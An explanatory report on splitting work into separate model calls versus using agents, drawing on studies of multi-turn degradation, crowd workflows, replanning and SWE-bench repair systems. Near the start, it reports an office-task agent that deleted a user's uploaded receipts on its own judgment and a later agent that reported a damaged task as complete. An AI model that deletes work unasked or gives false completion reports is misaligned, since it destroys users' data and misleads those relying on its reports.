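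Small steps can make it harder to recover from a mistake. *LEAD* (2026), whose title refers to a "no-recovery bottleneck", compares single long responses with one-move calls on the Towers of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. A call that receives only the current position has no record of the earlier moves, so if a wrong but legal move wins the vote, the next call will continue from there with no sign of the mistake.

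*OS-Marathon* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through the screen on long, repetitive office tasks such as expense claims. In one variant, a coordinating program split the task and gave each part to a new agent, which made the results worse. In one run, the first four parts went well, but the fifth agent decided that the uploaded receipts were wrong and deleted them, looked for the originals in the wrong folder, and reported failure. The sixth took over the damaged claim, misread its instructions as a request to upload the receipt, and reported that the task was complete. Unlike a single call, each agent could look around for itself, but none had enough information about the earlier work to repair the claim. Results improved when the agents had a person's demonstration of the task to follow.

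## Instructions delivered in pieces and the cost of restating context

MAKER's program could copy the complete state into every prompt, but a software project has far more state, and the files show only part of it. Suppose the web shop's developer has decided to write every date as year, month and day. She had considered changing the server's regional setting instead, but rejected that because the payroll report depends on it. If her next request contains only the current code, the model has no information about the payroll report and may suggest changing the setting.

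Each call starts without the user's earlier decisions, the options she rejected, her reasons and the contents of any file she leaves out. Before every request she has to spend time working out which of these matter, finding them and restating them, whereas the relay players lost time reading what others had written. Some of what matters may be tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words.

### The same instruction, whole and in pieces

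*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence on what happens when a model gets its information a little at a time. Its experiments used 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks, each split into small pieces. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to reach 60. (He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours.) In the split version, the model is first asked only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. It then gets the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate, each in a separate message.

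Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The model under test could try to answer at any point, and the conversation ended when it answered correctly or the pieces ran out. Besides doing arithmetic, the models wrote Python functions, database queries and commands for software interfaces, captioned tables, and summarised sets of about twenty documents. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each instruction ten times in each condition.

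Models scored on average 39% lower when an instruction arrived in pieces, one per message, than when it arrived whole. When the same pieces arrived together as a bulleted list in a single prompt, the models kept 95.1% of their whole-instruction score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The contrast was especially sharp for Gemini 2.5 Pro on software commands, where it scored 97.8 with the whole instruction, 98.1 with the joined pieces and 36.3 with one piece per message.

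Much of the fall in scores came from inconsistency. A model's score in its better runs dropped by 16%, while the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled. Models tended to propose a full answer before they had enough information, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on those assumptions even when later messages contradicted them. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, and their longer replies left more room for assumptions. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting the instruction across just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

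### Why the joined prompt resembles a separate call

By the last message of these conversations, the context held every piece of the instruction, along with the model's own replies. Until then, the model kept attempting the whole problem with only some of the requirements. By contrast, a person who splits her project into separate calls gives each call a small job and, if she has prepared it well, all the requirements for that job.

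The joined prompt is therefore the closer match to a well-prepared call, but it is idealised. Laban and colleagues started from a complete instruction, so their list included everything important and nothing from the rest of a project. The developer has no such list to copy. The 95% figure is better evidence of what a model can do when instructions are carefully restated than of how well people restate them.

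Two further conditions, which the researchers ran on four of the tasks, show why starting afresh helps.

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Pieces joined in one prompt | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a final message repeating them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |

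The final message in the last row contains the same information as the joined prompt, but it came after a longer conversation, and GPT-4o scored 14 points lower. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with the result.

In a seventh task, the work itself came in pieces. The model translated a ten-sentence German document into English, receiving two more sentences with each message. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini did worse than when it received the whole document at once. Laban and colleagues think this is because most sentences can be translated separately, but they note that their automatic score may miss inconsistencies across a document. The web shop's old records could be split in the same way, but the date repair couldn't, because whether the export script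 is correct depends on the import script.

### Results with newer models

The effect is smaller in newer models but has not disappeared. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the six tasks on five models. When the instruction came in pieces, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, and between 0.193 and 0.224 for the older GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. They then replayed the conversations with every earlier reply by the model replaced by the word "Acknowledged". The average score rose by only 0.027, which suggests that the models' own wrong guesses did not cause most of the loss. Padding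 the replacement to the length of the original reply made almost no difference, so the improvement did not come from having less to read.

That small average combines large gains on some tasks with large losses on others. Blanking the replies raised scores on software commands by 0.223 but lowered them on Python by 0.133, perhaps because the earlier replies contained usable drafts. On tasks graded only as right or wrong, it turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. A developer who starts a new call therefore discards bad guesses, but she should carry over any code that worked.

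On factual questions the loss is smaller. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on questions that require several linked facts. Scores fell by 17% when the models answered from memory and by 11.7% when a search system supplied documents. One model, Gemma-4-31B, lost less than a point with search, so the loss isn't inevitable.

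Handa and Azad also found that joining the pieces lowered the score in one case. With a keyword search engine called BM25, a joined list of clues scored 11.7 points lower than the original question and 5.2 points lower than the same clues sent one at a time. The engine searched for the words in the prompt, and it found 19% of the relevant passages with the list, compared with 46% with the original question. When a program uses a person's restatement to search, the wording has to be right as well as the facts.

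Real conversations show a related decline. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from patients' questions and their follow-ups, GPT-5 scored 75.2 on the first question and 59.0 on the third. Follow-up questions may be harder, though, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of the same instruction given whole and in pieces.

### The price of resending everything

The developer could avoid choosing what to restate by resending all of it. Suppose each of the 192 calls in the 16-hour task adds 500 tokens of state, about a page, and every request includes everything so far. The first call reads 500 tokens, the second 1,000 and the last 96,000. For N calls that each add s tokens, the total is

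s·N·(N + 1)/2

which here is 500 × 192 × 193 / 2, or about 9.3 million tokens. Because the total grows with the square of the number of calls, a 32-hour task with 384 calls would take about 37 million. Longer units reduce it considerably. If 32 half-hour calls add the same 96,000 tokens of state, 3,000 at a time, they read only 1.6 million.

Tokens cost little compared with working hours. At an assumed price of $5 per million, 9.3 million tokens cost about $46. The actual bill can be much lower because each prompt repeats nearly all of the previous one. A provider can cache the processed opening of a prompt and charge less when the next request begins with the same text.

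Nothing similar reduces the cost of having a person choose what to include in each call. If the developer spends one minute per call on this, it takes 3.2 hours, or $192 at an assumed $60 an hour. She has to rely on memory and searching, because by the last call the record runs to about 72,000 words and would take her nearly five hours to reread. Making a different selection for each call also changes the opening of the prompt, which makes the cache less useful.

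It is hard to write a rule for which of a model's earlier replies to keep. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse when given its instructions in pieces, and blanked one of its replies at a time. In 64% of the conversations, blanking at least one reply improved the result. But most individual replies made no difference, and some were helpful. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation predicted almost nothing about its effect. A simple policy such as keeping the latest exchanges would have missed many of the replies that mattered.

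### Long contexts and forgetful agents

Some models use long contexts less well than short ones, so resending everything doesn't always solve the problem. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of how well models use evidence from earlier in a long history, two small open models had deteriorated sharply by about 80,000 tokens, a length the developer's record would reach at call 160. The strongest commercial models in the test were stable, so the limit depends heavily on which model she uses. Shortening the history helped the two small models partly recover, but a larger model from the same family kept declining.

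Agents face this problem too. An agent's context fills with the files it opens, the output of its tests and its own reasoning, and a long project can exceed what the model can read at once. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares the result to a software project staffed by engineers on shifts, who each arrive with no memory of the previous shift. In a passage quoted in *Harness engineering guide*, Anthropic describes agents that tried to build a whole application at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. In the next session, the agent found the feature unfinished and undocumented and had to guess what had happened, much like a relay player opening a stranger's code.

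Anthropic's remedy was better handover notes. A first session sets up the project and its records, and each later session makes limited progress and leaves a structured update. Anthropic says a session with an empty context can quickly establish where the work stands from a progress file and the project's version history, which records every saved change. According to a talk summary by AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, the first session also writes a list of features, with a mark for each one that passes its tests. The agent doesn't have to infer from the code which parts are finished.

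Notes and summaries still leave things out. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that summarising a context or trimming old material involves irreversible choices, and it is hard to know what later steps will need. Anthropic's newer system keeps a complete log outside the context, and the model can retrieve any part of it. If a summary omits the reason for rejecting the regional setting, an agent with access to the log can still find it there. The developer can keep a log of her calls too, but she has to notice that something is missing and search for it herself.

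A better model can also make a remedy unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as its context filled, so Anthropic set up its system to restart the model with a fresh context. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't wrap up early, so the restarts were no longer needed.

### What better records gain, and what they cost

Zheng, Fang and colleagues measured some of these effects in *OneDayAgent* (2026), an agent system for everyday jobs such as researching a topic and producing a slide deck. The system splits a request into at most six subtasks. Each subtask passes on a short answer and the files it produced, but not the full record of its steps. At the end, the system checks the finished product against the original request and repairs any faults it finds. The researchers ran four versions of the system on 104 tasks, all with the same model, GLM-5.2.

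| Version | Score (0 to 1) | Average minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Neither splitting nor a final check | 0.771 | 27.6 |
| Splitting only | 0.804 | 38.1 |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 |

Splitting helped a little, but the final check helped just as much and added two minutes, compared with ten for splitting. With 104 tasks, differences of two or three points may partly be chance. Splitting may have mattered more for preventing complete failures, since it reduced the number of tasks that scored zero from nine to three. The memory features, including summaries of long documents and of earlier steps, stayed on in all four versions. When Zheng and colleagues switched them off, the agent overflowed its context or lost its state and could not finish. Their experiment shows that this agent needed records, but not how much one kind of record adds over another.

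Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, looked more closely at what a record has to contain. They gave agents packages of instructions for particular jobs and compared two ways of using them. In one, the agent loaded the instructions into its own context and worked there. In the other, it started a *subagent*, a separate agent with a fresh context, which received the instructions and necessary inputs and returned only its result. A subagent can take many steps and use tools, but like a call, it depends on what it receives at the start.

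With the benchmark's original, human-written packages, the single context matched or beat subagents for every model. Few of those packages stated a job's required inputs or expected output. The researchers then made new packages that described a procedure and specified its inputs and outputs. With these, subagents did better, and smaller models gained most. Subagents also held up better when the researchers filled the main agent's context with descriptions of irrelevant tools.

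The researchers derived the new packages from successful runs on the same benchmark tasks, an advantage that a developer starting a new project would lack. They could do this for only 64 of the 87 tasks. The packages also differed from the originals in more than their inputs and outputs, so the results don't isolate the effect of stating these clearly. Still, the results fit the other evidence that a fresh context works well when someone has specified the job, and poorly when the helper has to work out what the main agent wanted.

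For the stronger models, using subagents with fresh contexts made the longest context in a run shorter on more than 80% of tasks. But total token use was considerably higher, because each subagent needed its own copy of information that the main agent already had. When a person makes separate calls instead, at least some of this duplication takes up their time.

### Short calls or poor records

Poor records, rather than short calls, caused most of the loss in these experiments. Models lost a third or more of their score when the information was scattered across a conversation, even though all of it was still in view, and almost none when one prompt stated everything. Agents that could work for hours still lost track of their work when they had no notes from earlier sessions.

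The model can help the developer keep better records. She can end each request by asking for an updated list of decisions, rejected options and reasons, then save the list and paste it into the next call. The model remains non-agentic, because she keeps the list and decides what to do with it. If the list and the relevant files come to 5,000 tokens per call, 192 calls use 960,000 input tokens. She has to check each update, because a reason dropped from the list will be missing from every later call. Checking a few changed lines should take less time than writing the list herself, though none of these experiments timed a person doing it.

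Single calls do have one inherent disadvantage, which is that the model cannot open a file it finds it needs, as an agent can. If the import script is missing, the model can at best report that, and the developer then has to send another request. If that happened on one call in five, it would add 38 requests, or about an hour and a quarter at two minutes each. The damage is greater if the model invents the script's contents and continues, much as the models in Laban and colleagues' conversations filled in requirements they had not yet received.

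## Fixed plans and replanning in crowd work and AI planners

A missing file requires one more request from the developer, but other discoveries change the remaining work. A *static plan* is a decomposition that is fixed before work begins and stays the same whatever the intermediate results. *Replanning* means changing the remaining subtasks, or the goal, in response to those results. MAKER could follow a static plan because moving a disk in the Towers of Hanoi never reveals anything new, but few projects are so predictable.

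### How one result can undo a plan

Suppose the web shop began sending payment reminders last summer, and an analyst wants to know whether customers now pay sooner. She writes eight requests in advance. In the first seven, she asks the model for code to load the invoices and payments, calculate how long each customer took to pay, plot the results, remove impossible values, compare the months before and after the reminders began, repeat the comparison for each country, and test whether the difference could be due to chance. In the eighth, she asks for a summary.

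When she runs the code for the plot, hundreds of customers seem to have paid before the shop issued their invoices. This is because the old export script wrote dates with the month first, and the new code reads them with the day first. An invoice from 4 March was saved as 03/04, which the new code reads as 3 April, so a payment on 18 March seems to come sixteen days before the invoice. Staff had also corrected some dates by hand without noting which ones, so she can't fix the problem by swapping the day and month in every date.

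The fourth request would now do harm, because it would delete the invoices with negative delays but keep those whose delays the same fault had made too long. For example, an invoice of 3 April that a customer paid in 14 days would show a believable delay of 44 days. The plan also lacks a step for recovering the true dates from the shop's order database. If the shop has deleted those records, the analyst can use only invoices from after the twelfth of each month, because a date like 04/20 has only one possible reading. She must then answer a narrower question.

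A program that sent all eight requests automatically would still produce a summary, and each answer might be correct for the request it was given. Voting would not help, because every vote would be based on the same wrong dates.

### Small programming jobs for crowds

Paid crowd workers did subtasks lasting a few minutes well before language models could. On platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, people complete small jobs that a workflow links together. *Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017) credits this approach with successes in labelling galaxies, copyediting and transcribing speech in real time. Chains of AI calls resemble these workflows closely enough that *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), a review of 107 papers, describes both with one set of objectives and tactics.

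Programming is a harder test because the pieces have to work together. Thomas LaToza, a software engineering researcher at George Mason University, helped develop CrowdCode, in which one worker might write the tests for a function while another wrote its code. The two sometimes interpreted the function's description differently. *Crowdsourced Behavior-Driven Development* (Aghayi, LaToza and colleagues, 2019) describes Crowd Microservices, a system designed to avoid this by having the same worker write both. The worker has 15 minutes to choose one behaviour of a function, write a test for it, write the code and debug it. A second worker then rates the result from one to five stars, and a rating of three or less creates a new microtask to repair it.

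Nine workers used the system to build the service behind a simple to-do list. They submitted 350 microtasks, with a median time of under five minutes, and correctly implemented 27 of the 34 intended behaviours. That is about ten microtasks, including reviews, per intended behaviour for a very small program.

The plan in Crowd Microservices could grow as people worked. A worker who needed a new function could describe it and leave it for others to write. But if an existing function lacked a necessary input, the worker could not add one, because other code that the worker couldn't see already used the function. The worker could only report the issue, and work on that function stopped until the client who had ordered the software resolved the problem.

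*Can Microtask Programming Work in Industry?* (Saito and Aghayi, 2020) describes a trial with LaToza at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT. Two full-time engineers and six employees with spare time from other projects rebuilt a web application for closing the company's accounts. One of the engineers kept the parts that required knowledge of the whole system and split the rest into 50 microtasks. In seven weeks the team had a working application with only minor defects, and the six part-time workers had written 36% of its code. NTT had used the previous version for five years, which probably made the requirements easier to settle in advance.

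The engineer spent 40 hours turning the design into specifications and preparing microtasks, or 48 minutes per microtask. Workers said a server-side microtask took them 20 to 60 minutes, so preparing one took about as long as doing it. Some of that design work would have been necessary anyway, and the engineer said the arrangement saved him time. But he found it hard to judge how much a stranger needed to know. He spent another 40 hours testing the assembled system.

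Two microtasks at NTT contradicted each other. One worker wrote a test that called a function with empty parameters, and the test passed. A second worker then completed a microtask that required the function to have parameters, which made the test fail. Both workers had followed their instructions, and the conflict in the plan appeared only when somebody combined their work.

### Experts with a fixed workflow

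Using experts did not solve this problem. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (2014), Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues organised paid experts into sequences of linked tasks and handoffs. Valentine and Retelny's group later tried these "flash teams" on open-ended projects, but the teams "kept failing" because nobody could split the goals completely in advance. The tasks, roles and dependencies stayed the same whatever the experts found.

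Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine studied fixed workflows further in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017). *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021), a set of 1Cademy study notes that appears to summarise their paper, reports that workers sometimes found a better approach but the workflow kept them from using it. Workers also tended to think about their own step rather than the final product, because each person could finish a step alone.

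A more capable model in a fixed workflow has the same limitation as these experts. Even if its output includes a warning that the payment dates look wrong, the workflow sends the same next request.

### Flash organizations

Valentine and colleagues replaced the fixed sequence with a temporary organisation. A leader hires workers into roles and teams through Foundry, a web platform that also displays the current plan. Anyone can copy the plan, edit the copy and submit the changes to the person one level up, who accepts or rejects them. Programmers use a similar procedure, the pull request, to propose changes to shared code.

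Three leaders from outside the research group each had six weeks to complete a project. One built an app for ambulance crews to report injuries to a hospital before arrival, another made a storytelling card game, and the third built a web portal for planning client workshops. Together they employed 93 workers, who completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours. The tasks took hours rather than minutes, with a median of three hours. All three leaders were satisfied, and expert reviewers rated the products acceptable.

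The plans changed in all the ways that the analyst's might. After emergency workers tried an early version of the ambulance app, the team had to redesign it for the most serious injuries and added 15 tasks. The card game's leaders hired twelve poets to write its cards, then realised that the poems needed a consistent tone and hired another poet to revise them. With a week left, they also decided to add a mobile app and a website, which required more than 50 changes to the plan. The workshop portal's leader feared missing the budget and deadline, so the teams agreed on a less ambitious product.

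| Project | Spending | Plan changes | Changes per $1,000 | Share proposed by the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance app | $46,191 | 335 | 7 | 7% |
| Card game | $6,650 | 113 | 17 | 21% |
| Workshop portal | $36,604 | 118 | 3 | 67% |

The card game cost less than a fifth as much as the workshop portal but needed nearly as many changes. Spending is a rough measure of work, so the amount of work in a project was a poor guide to how much replanning it needed. Some of the changes were small, such as giving a task more time.

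Over the three projects, the plan changed about once for every six hours of work. Leaders proposed 22% of the changes, team leads 68% and other workers 9%. (The text of *Flash Organizations* swaps the leaders' and other workers' shares, but its figures for each project add up to the ones given here.) A person who directs a model through separate calls has no team leads, so she must make nearly all the changes herself.

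Valentine and colleagues aimed to show that such an organisation can complete open-ended work, and did not compare it with a matched group on a fixed plan. Their earlier failures with flash teams suggest that adaptation mattered, but do not show how much. Adaptation also had drawbacks. Some workers felt that constant changes had replaced careful planning. Workers also saw little reason to update the task list for small bug fixes, and handled them directly among themselves.

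### Models that split a task when they get stuck

AI planners can also fix all the subtasks first or revise them along the way. *ADaPT* (2023), an early example of revision, splits a task only when the model carrying it out struggles, and splits the pieces again if they are still too hard. A stronger model therefore gets larger pieces, whereas a planner that fixes the subtasks first has to estimate the right size in advance.

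The researchers tested it on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores; WebShop, a simulated online shop; and TextCraft, which involves crafting items from recipes as in Minecraft. Its success rates were up to 28.3, 27 and 33 percentage points higher, respectively, than those of existing methods, though the gain over a typical competitor was smaller. The models they used were much weaker than today's, which may need less help with such tasks.

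A person can use the same approach to save time. Suppose she first splits the 16-hour task from the labour account into 32 half-hour calls, and splits a piece into six five-minute calls only if the first answer fails her check. If a quarter of the pieces fail, she makes 80 calls instead of 192. If each call takes two minutes of her time, she spends 2.7 hours instead of 6.4. This assumes that she notices the failures and that a half-hour request takes no longer to write and check than a five-minute one.

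Splitting a task only after a failure would not have fixed the payment analysis, though, because the plotting code ran without an error. The planner would have responded only if the model had judged the plot itself to be wrong. The goals in *ADaPT*'s tests also do not change during a task. For example, a player who has to craft an item never learns halfway through that a different item would be more useful.

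### A person who replans between calls

The analyst can replan after any call. When she sees the negative delays, she can drop the last five requests, ask the model how to find the affected invoices, and write a new plan from the answer. Splitting a task into calls therefore doesn't require a fixed plan, and the model remains non-agentic.

Turkomatic, an earlier crowd system, also depended on this kind of supervision. It asked crowd workers both to split a complex task and to do the pieces. According to 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, unsupervised workers had trouble planning. They did better when the requester recruited more knowledgeable people and could review and edit the work in progress. The requester spent less time planning beforehand but had to monitor the work while it ran.

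For a person directing a model, each change of plan has its own cost. If the plan changes C times, the extra time is

C·(R + d·o)

where R is the time to work out what went wrong and revise the plan, d is the number of finished calls that she has to redo, and o is her time per call. Suppose she needs 20 minutes to revise the plan and has to redo ten calls at two minutes each. Every change then costs her 40 minutes. The table adds this to the time for five-minute calls, again leaving out the initial planning and the final joining.

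| Changes of plan | Her time on a 16-hour task | Her time on a 32-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 hours | 12.8 hours |
| 3 | 8.4 hours | 14.8 hours |
| 10 | 13.1 hours | 19.5 hours |
| 20 | 19.7 hours | 26.1 hours |

A 32-hour task whose plan changes three times takes less of her time than a 16-hour task whose plan changes twenty times. If the plan for the 16-hour task changes 15 or more times, she would be better off doing the work herself.

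At the flash organizations' rate of one change per six hours of work, a 16-hour task would have about three changes. That estimate may be too low for five-minute calls, because workers with tasks of about three hours could deal with many small surprises without changing the shared plan, as they did with the bug fixes. A model used through single calls would pass each of those surprises back to the person. Most would take her much less than 40 minutes, but she would have to be available for all of them, while an agent could look into the strange dates overnight.

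She can reduce the interruptions by writing several requests at once and letting a program send them. But when the plan changes, the unused requests in that batch are wasted. Suppose she writes m requests at a time at two minutes each, spends five minutes reviewing each batch, and loses half a batch on average when the plan changes. For N calls and C changes, reviewing takes 5N/m minutes and the lost requests cost C·m minutes. The total is lowest at

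m = √(5N/C)

With 192 calls and three changes, she should write about 18 requests at a time, and reviews and lost requests together take about 1.8 hours. With twenty changes, the best batch is about seven requests, and the total rises to about 4.6 hours. A fixed plan for all 192 calls makes sense only if she expects almost no changes.

Crowd researchers have looked for ways to reduce this supervision. 1Cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2021) lists proposals such as a panic button for workers who think the task design needs to change and a way for later workers to return faulty work to an earlier stage. It also suggests hiring project managers to watch the workflow and respond to these alarms.

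The analyst could ask the model in each request to report anything that casts doubt on the plan, and have her program stop whenever it does. She would then need to step in only after such a report, provided that the model has enough information to make one. In the payment analysis, when the model is asked to remove impossible values, it might well report that there are too many to be typing errors. By the time the program asks for a test of whether the difference could be chance, the negative delays are gone and the remaining numbers look ordinary, so the model would have little reason to report a problem.

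## Hand-written repair pipelines against coding agents

A program that sends requests to a model in a fixed order can handle only the problems its developers anticipated. This may be enough for software repair, because most bugs call for the same steps of finding the faulty code, changing it and running the tests. Researchers have compared such programs with agents on hundreds of real bugs, sometimes using the same model for both.

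### Anthropic's advice on workflows and agents

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from December 2024, distinguishes workflows, in which developers set the steps, from agents, in which the model chooses them. It advises developers to start with the simplest system that works, which for many applications is a single call with relevant documents and a few examples. Workflows suit well-defined tasks that split cleanly into fixed subtasks, and they give more predictable results than agents. Agents suit open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be known in advance, but they cost more, their errors can compound, and their users have to trust the model's decisions.

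A workflow can contain choices and loops. For example, one call may write a draft and another criticise it, repeating until the draft is good enough. Anthropic's definition of a workflow even includes designs in which a central model splits the task and hands out the pieces. Anthropic recommends this design for changes to software, because the number of files that need editing depends on the task. This advice suggests that a fixed sequence of calls would be a poor way to repair bugs.

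### How Agentless repairs a bug

*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested such a sequence. The program takes a written bug report and the project's code, and follows the same steps every time. Its calls go to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The model first receives the report and the names of the project's files and folders, and lists the files that probably need a change. A separate search compares the report with the code itself. The program combines the two lists and keeps three files. The model then gets an outline of these files, with the names of functions and classes but not their code, and picks the relevant ones. Finally, it receives the code of those parts and marks the places to edit. The program makes this last request four times because the answers vary.

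Each step leaves less code for the next call to read, but sometimes discards the code that the project's developers changed in their own repair.

| After this step | Average lines of code left | Bugs for which the right code remained |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing files | 3,424 | 82% |
| Choosing functions and classes | 698 | 58% |
| Choosing places to edit, per attempt | 165 to 213 | 48% to 50% |

When Xia and colleagues sent the model complete files instead of outlines, it kept the right functions in 54% of cases, fewer than with outlines, and the step cost seven times as much.

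For each of the four sets of places, the program requests ten patches, or proposed changes to the code. It then chooses among the 40 candidates, partly by counting identical patches as votes. Before counting, it removes comments and puts every patch into a standard layout to eliminate superficial differences.

The program also uses tests to choose among the 40 patches. None of the project's existing tests shows the new bug, so the program has the model write 40 tests meant to reproduce it. It runs them on the unrepaired code, discards those that don't show the bug, and keeps the most common of the rest. It then keeps the patches that break the fewest existing tests, narrows those to the ones that pass the new test, and submits the one with the most votes.

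The new tests were often wrong. For 213 of the 300 bugs, the program found a test that seemed to reproduce the bug, but the developers' own repair passed only 94 of these tests. Voting alone picked a correct patch for 77 bugs. Adding the existing tests raised this to 81, and adding the new tests, despite their errors, raised it to 96. At least one of the 40 patches was correct for 126 bugs, so for 30 bugs the program had a correct patch but didn't pick it.

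### The first results

The bugs came from SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 problems from 12 popular open-source Python projects. Each problem consists of a real report and the code as it stood at the time, and a patch counts as working if it passes hidden tests. Agentless used SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version with 300 problems.

Agentless solved 32% of the bugs at an average cost of $0.70 per bug attempted: $0.15 for finding the code, $0.29 for writing patches and $0.26 for choosing one. SWE-agent, a well-known agent, solved 18.3% with the same model, at $2.53 per bug attempted. Each solved bug therefore cost about $2.20 with Agentless and $13.80 with SWE-agent.

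Xia and colleagues blamed the agents' difficulties on the number of decisions they had to make. An agent could take 30 or 40 turns on one bug, misuse a tool, and then build on the mistake. The model in Agentless had far fewer chances to make mistakes.

Agentless beat every open-source agent in the comparison, but eight closed-source systems did better, the best of which solved 43% of the problems. One of the eight, MentatBot, solved 38% using GPT-4o, the same model Agentless used, so Agentless had not reached the limit of what that model could do. Not all agents were expensive. Moatless, an open-source agent, solved 24.7% with GPT-4o at $0.14 per problem, or about $0.57 per solved bug.

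The bug reports also differed in how much they helped locate the bug. About half named the file to change. Agentless did about as well as the closed-source agents when a report named the location, included an error trace or contained useful search terms. When a report had none of these clues, the agents did better, probably because they could keep searching the code.

### Going back after a wrong diagnosis

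Suppose Agentless receives the web shop's report about wrong dates, and its list of three files includes the export script but not the import script. Every patch that corrects the dates would then break the import test, so the program would discard these partial repairs and keep patches that break nothing because they leave the dates unchanged. The model might prevent this by marking the import test in advance as one that the repair may break, but the program would still have no step for adding the import script to its list.

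*PatchPilot* (Li, Tang et al., 2025) makes this criticism of Agentless, calling its sequence "overly restrictive". If no patch passes the tests, Agentless can't revise its diagnosis or improve a partly correct patch. The PatchPilot program ranks a patch that fixes the reported bug above one that merely breaks nothing. If even the best patch fails a test, the program sends it back to the model with the test results and asks for a better version. If a whole batch of patches passes no new tests, the program uses the results to search for the faulty code again. In the date repair, the failed import test would probably lead it to the import script.

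On SWE-bench Lite, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this ability to go back raised the number of solved problems from 125 to 136. An earlier change had raised it more, from 98 to 116, when Li and colleagues gave the model tools for searching the code and had it plan each patch before writing it.

PatchPilot shows that a workflow can recover from a wrong diagnosis if its developers foresaw that kind of failure. But it replans only in the ways they wrote down. It can look for the bug elsewhere, but it has no step for deciding that the report is mistaken or that the project needs a different change. It is also a weaker test of separate calls because the model works as a small agent during search, choosing what to look up and reading the result before continuing.

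### The same model on both sides

Several systems have used Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that human developers checked before OpenAI released it in August 2024. Because these systems share a model, though perhaps not the same release of it, their methods can be compared. Li and colleagues give the costs and most of the results, and Xia and colleagues list the result for Anthropic's own agent.

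| System | Who decides the steps | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's simple agent | The model | 49.0% | not reported |
| Agentless | People | 50.8% | $1.19 |
| OpenHands | The model | 53.0% | $2.19 |
| PatchPilot | People, with steps for going back | 53.6% | $0.99 |

Agentless solved 254 problems and OpenHands, an open-source agent, solved 265. Two equally good systems, each with an even chance of solving any problem, would differ by at least 11 problems about half the time. With this model, a fixed sequence of separate calls therefore did about as well as the agents, and it cost little more than half as much as OpenHands.

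A weaker model seems to have gained more from a human plan. Li and colleagues took 45 problems that both PatchPilot and OpenHands had solved before, and ran each system on them three times with GPT-4o. PatchPilot solved 30, 32 and 35, while OpenHands solved 15, 20 and 21 at more than twice the cost. The large gap between the averages is more informative than the variation between runs, because three runs are too few to compare how much the results vary. Li and colleagues nonetheless present the results as evidence that PatchPilot is more stable.

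Better models have since improved agents' results. Anthropic's simple agent solved 49% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Claude 4 Opus in 2025. Agentless might have gained as much from the same change of model, but none of these comparisons includes Agentless with Claude 4 Opus.

### What the leaderboards show

In *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, Martinez and Franch (2026) examined every result that companies, universities and individuals had submitted to two public rankings by 17 July 2025. They sorted the systems by who wrote the sequence of steps, how much freedom the model had within it, and how many agents took part. They had enough information to classify 83 of the 99 entries for SWE-bench Verified.

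| Control over the steps | Entries | Median score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, no agents | 14 | 24.7% | 50.8% |
| Fixed order, an agent in one stage | 4 | 53.7% | 68.2% |
| Fixed order, agents in several stages | 5 | 63.4% | 75.2% |
| Human-written stages, one agent choosing its path | 10 | 56.0% | 70.8% |
| Human-written stages, several agents choosing | 15 | 40.6% | 74.4% |
| One agent in full control | 31 | 54.2% | 73.2% |
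| Several agents in full control | 4 | 54.5% | 62.2% |

The best system with a fixed order of steps beat the best single agent by only two percentage points, or ten problems, so a human-written order did not obviously hurt performance. But all the leading systems let the model choose its own actions at some stage, and the best system without agents, a version of Agentless, was more than 20 points behind.

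That gap in medians and maxima overstates the value of agents, because it also reflects differences between models. The group without agents includes the benchmark's original baselines, which searched once for relevant files and then requested a patch; the best of them solved 7%. The highest scores all came from systems using the newer Claude 4 models.

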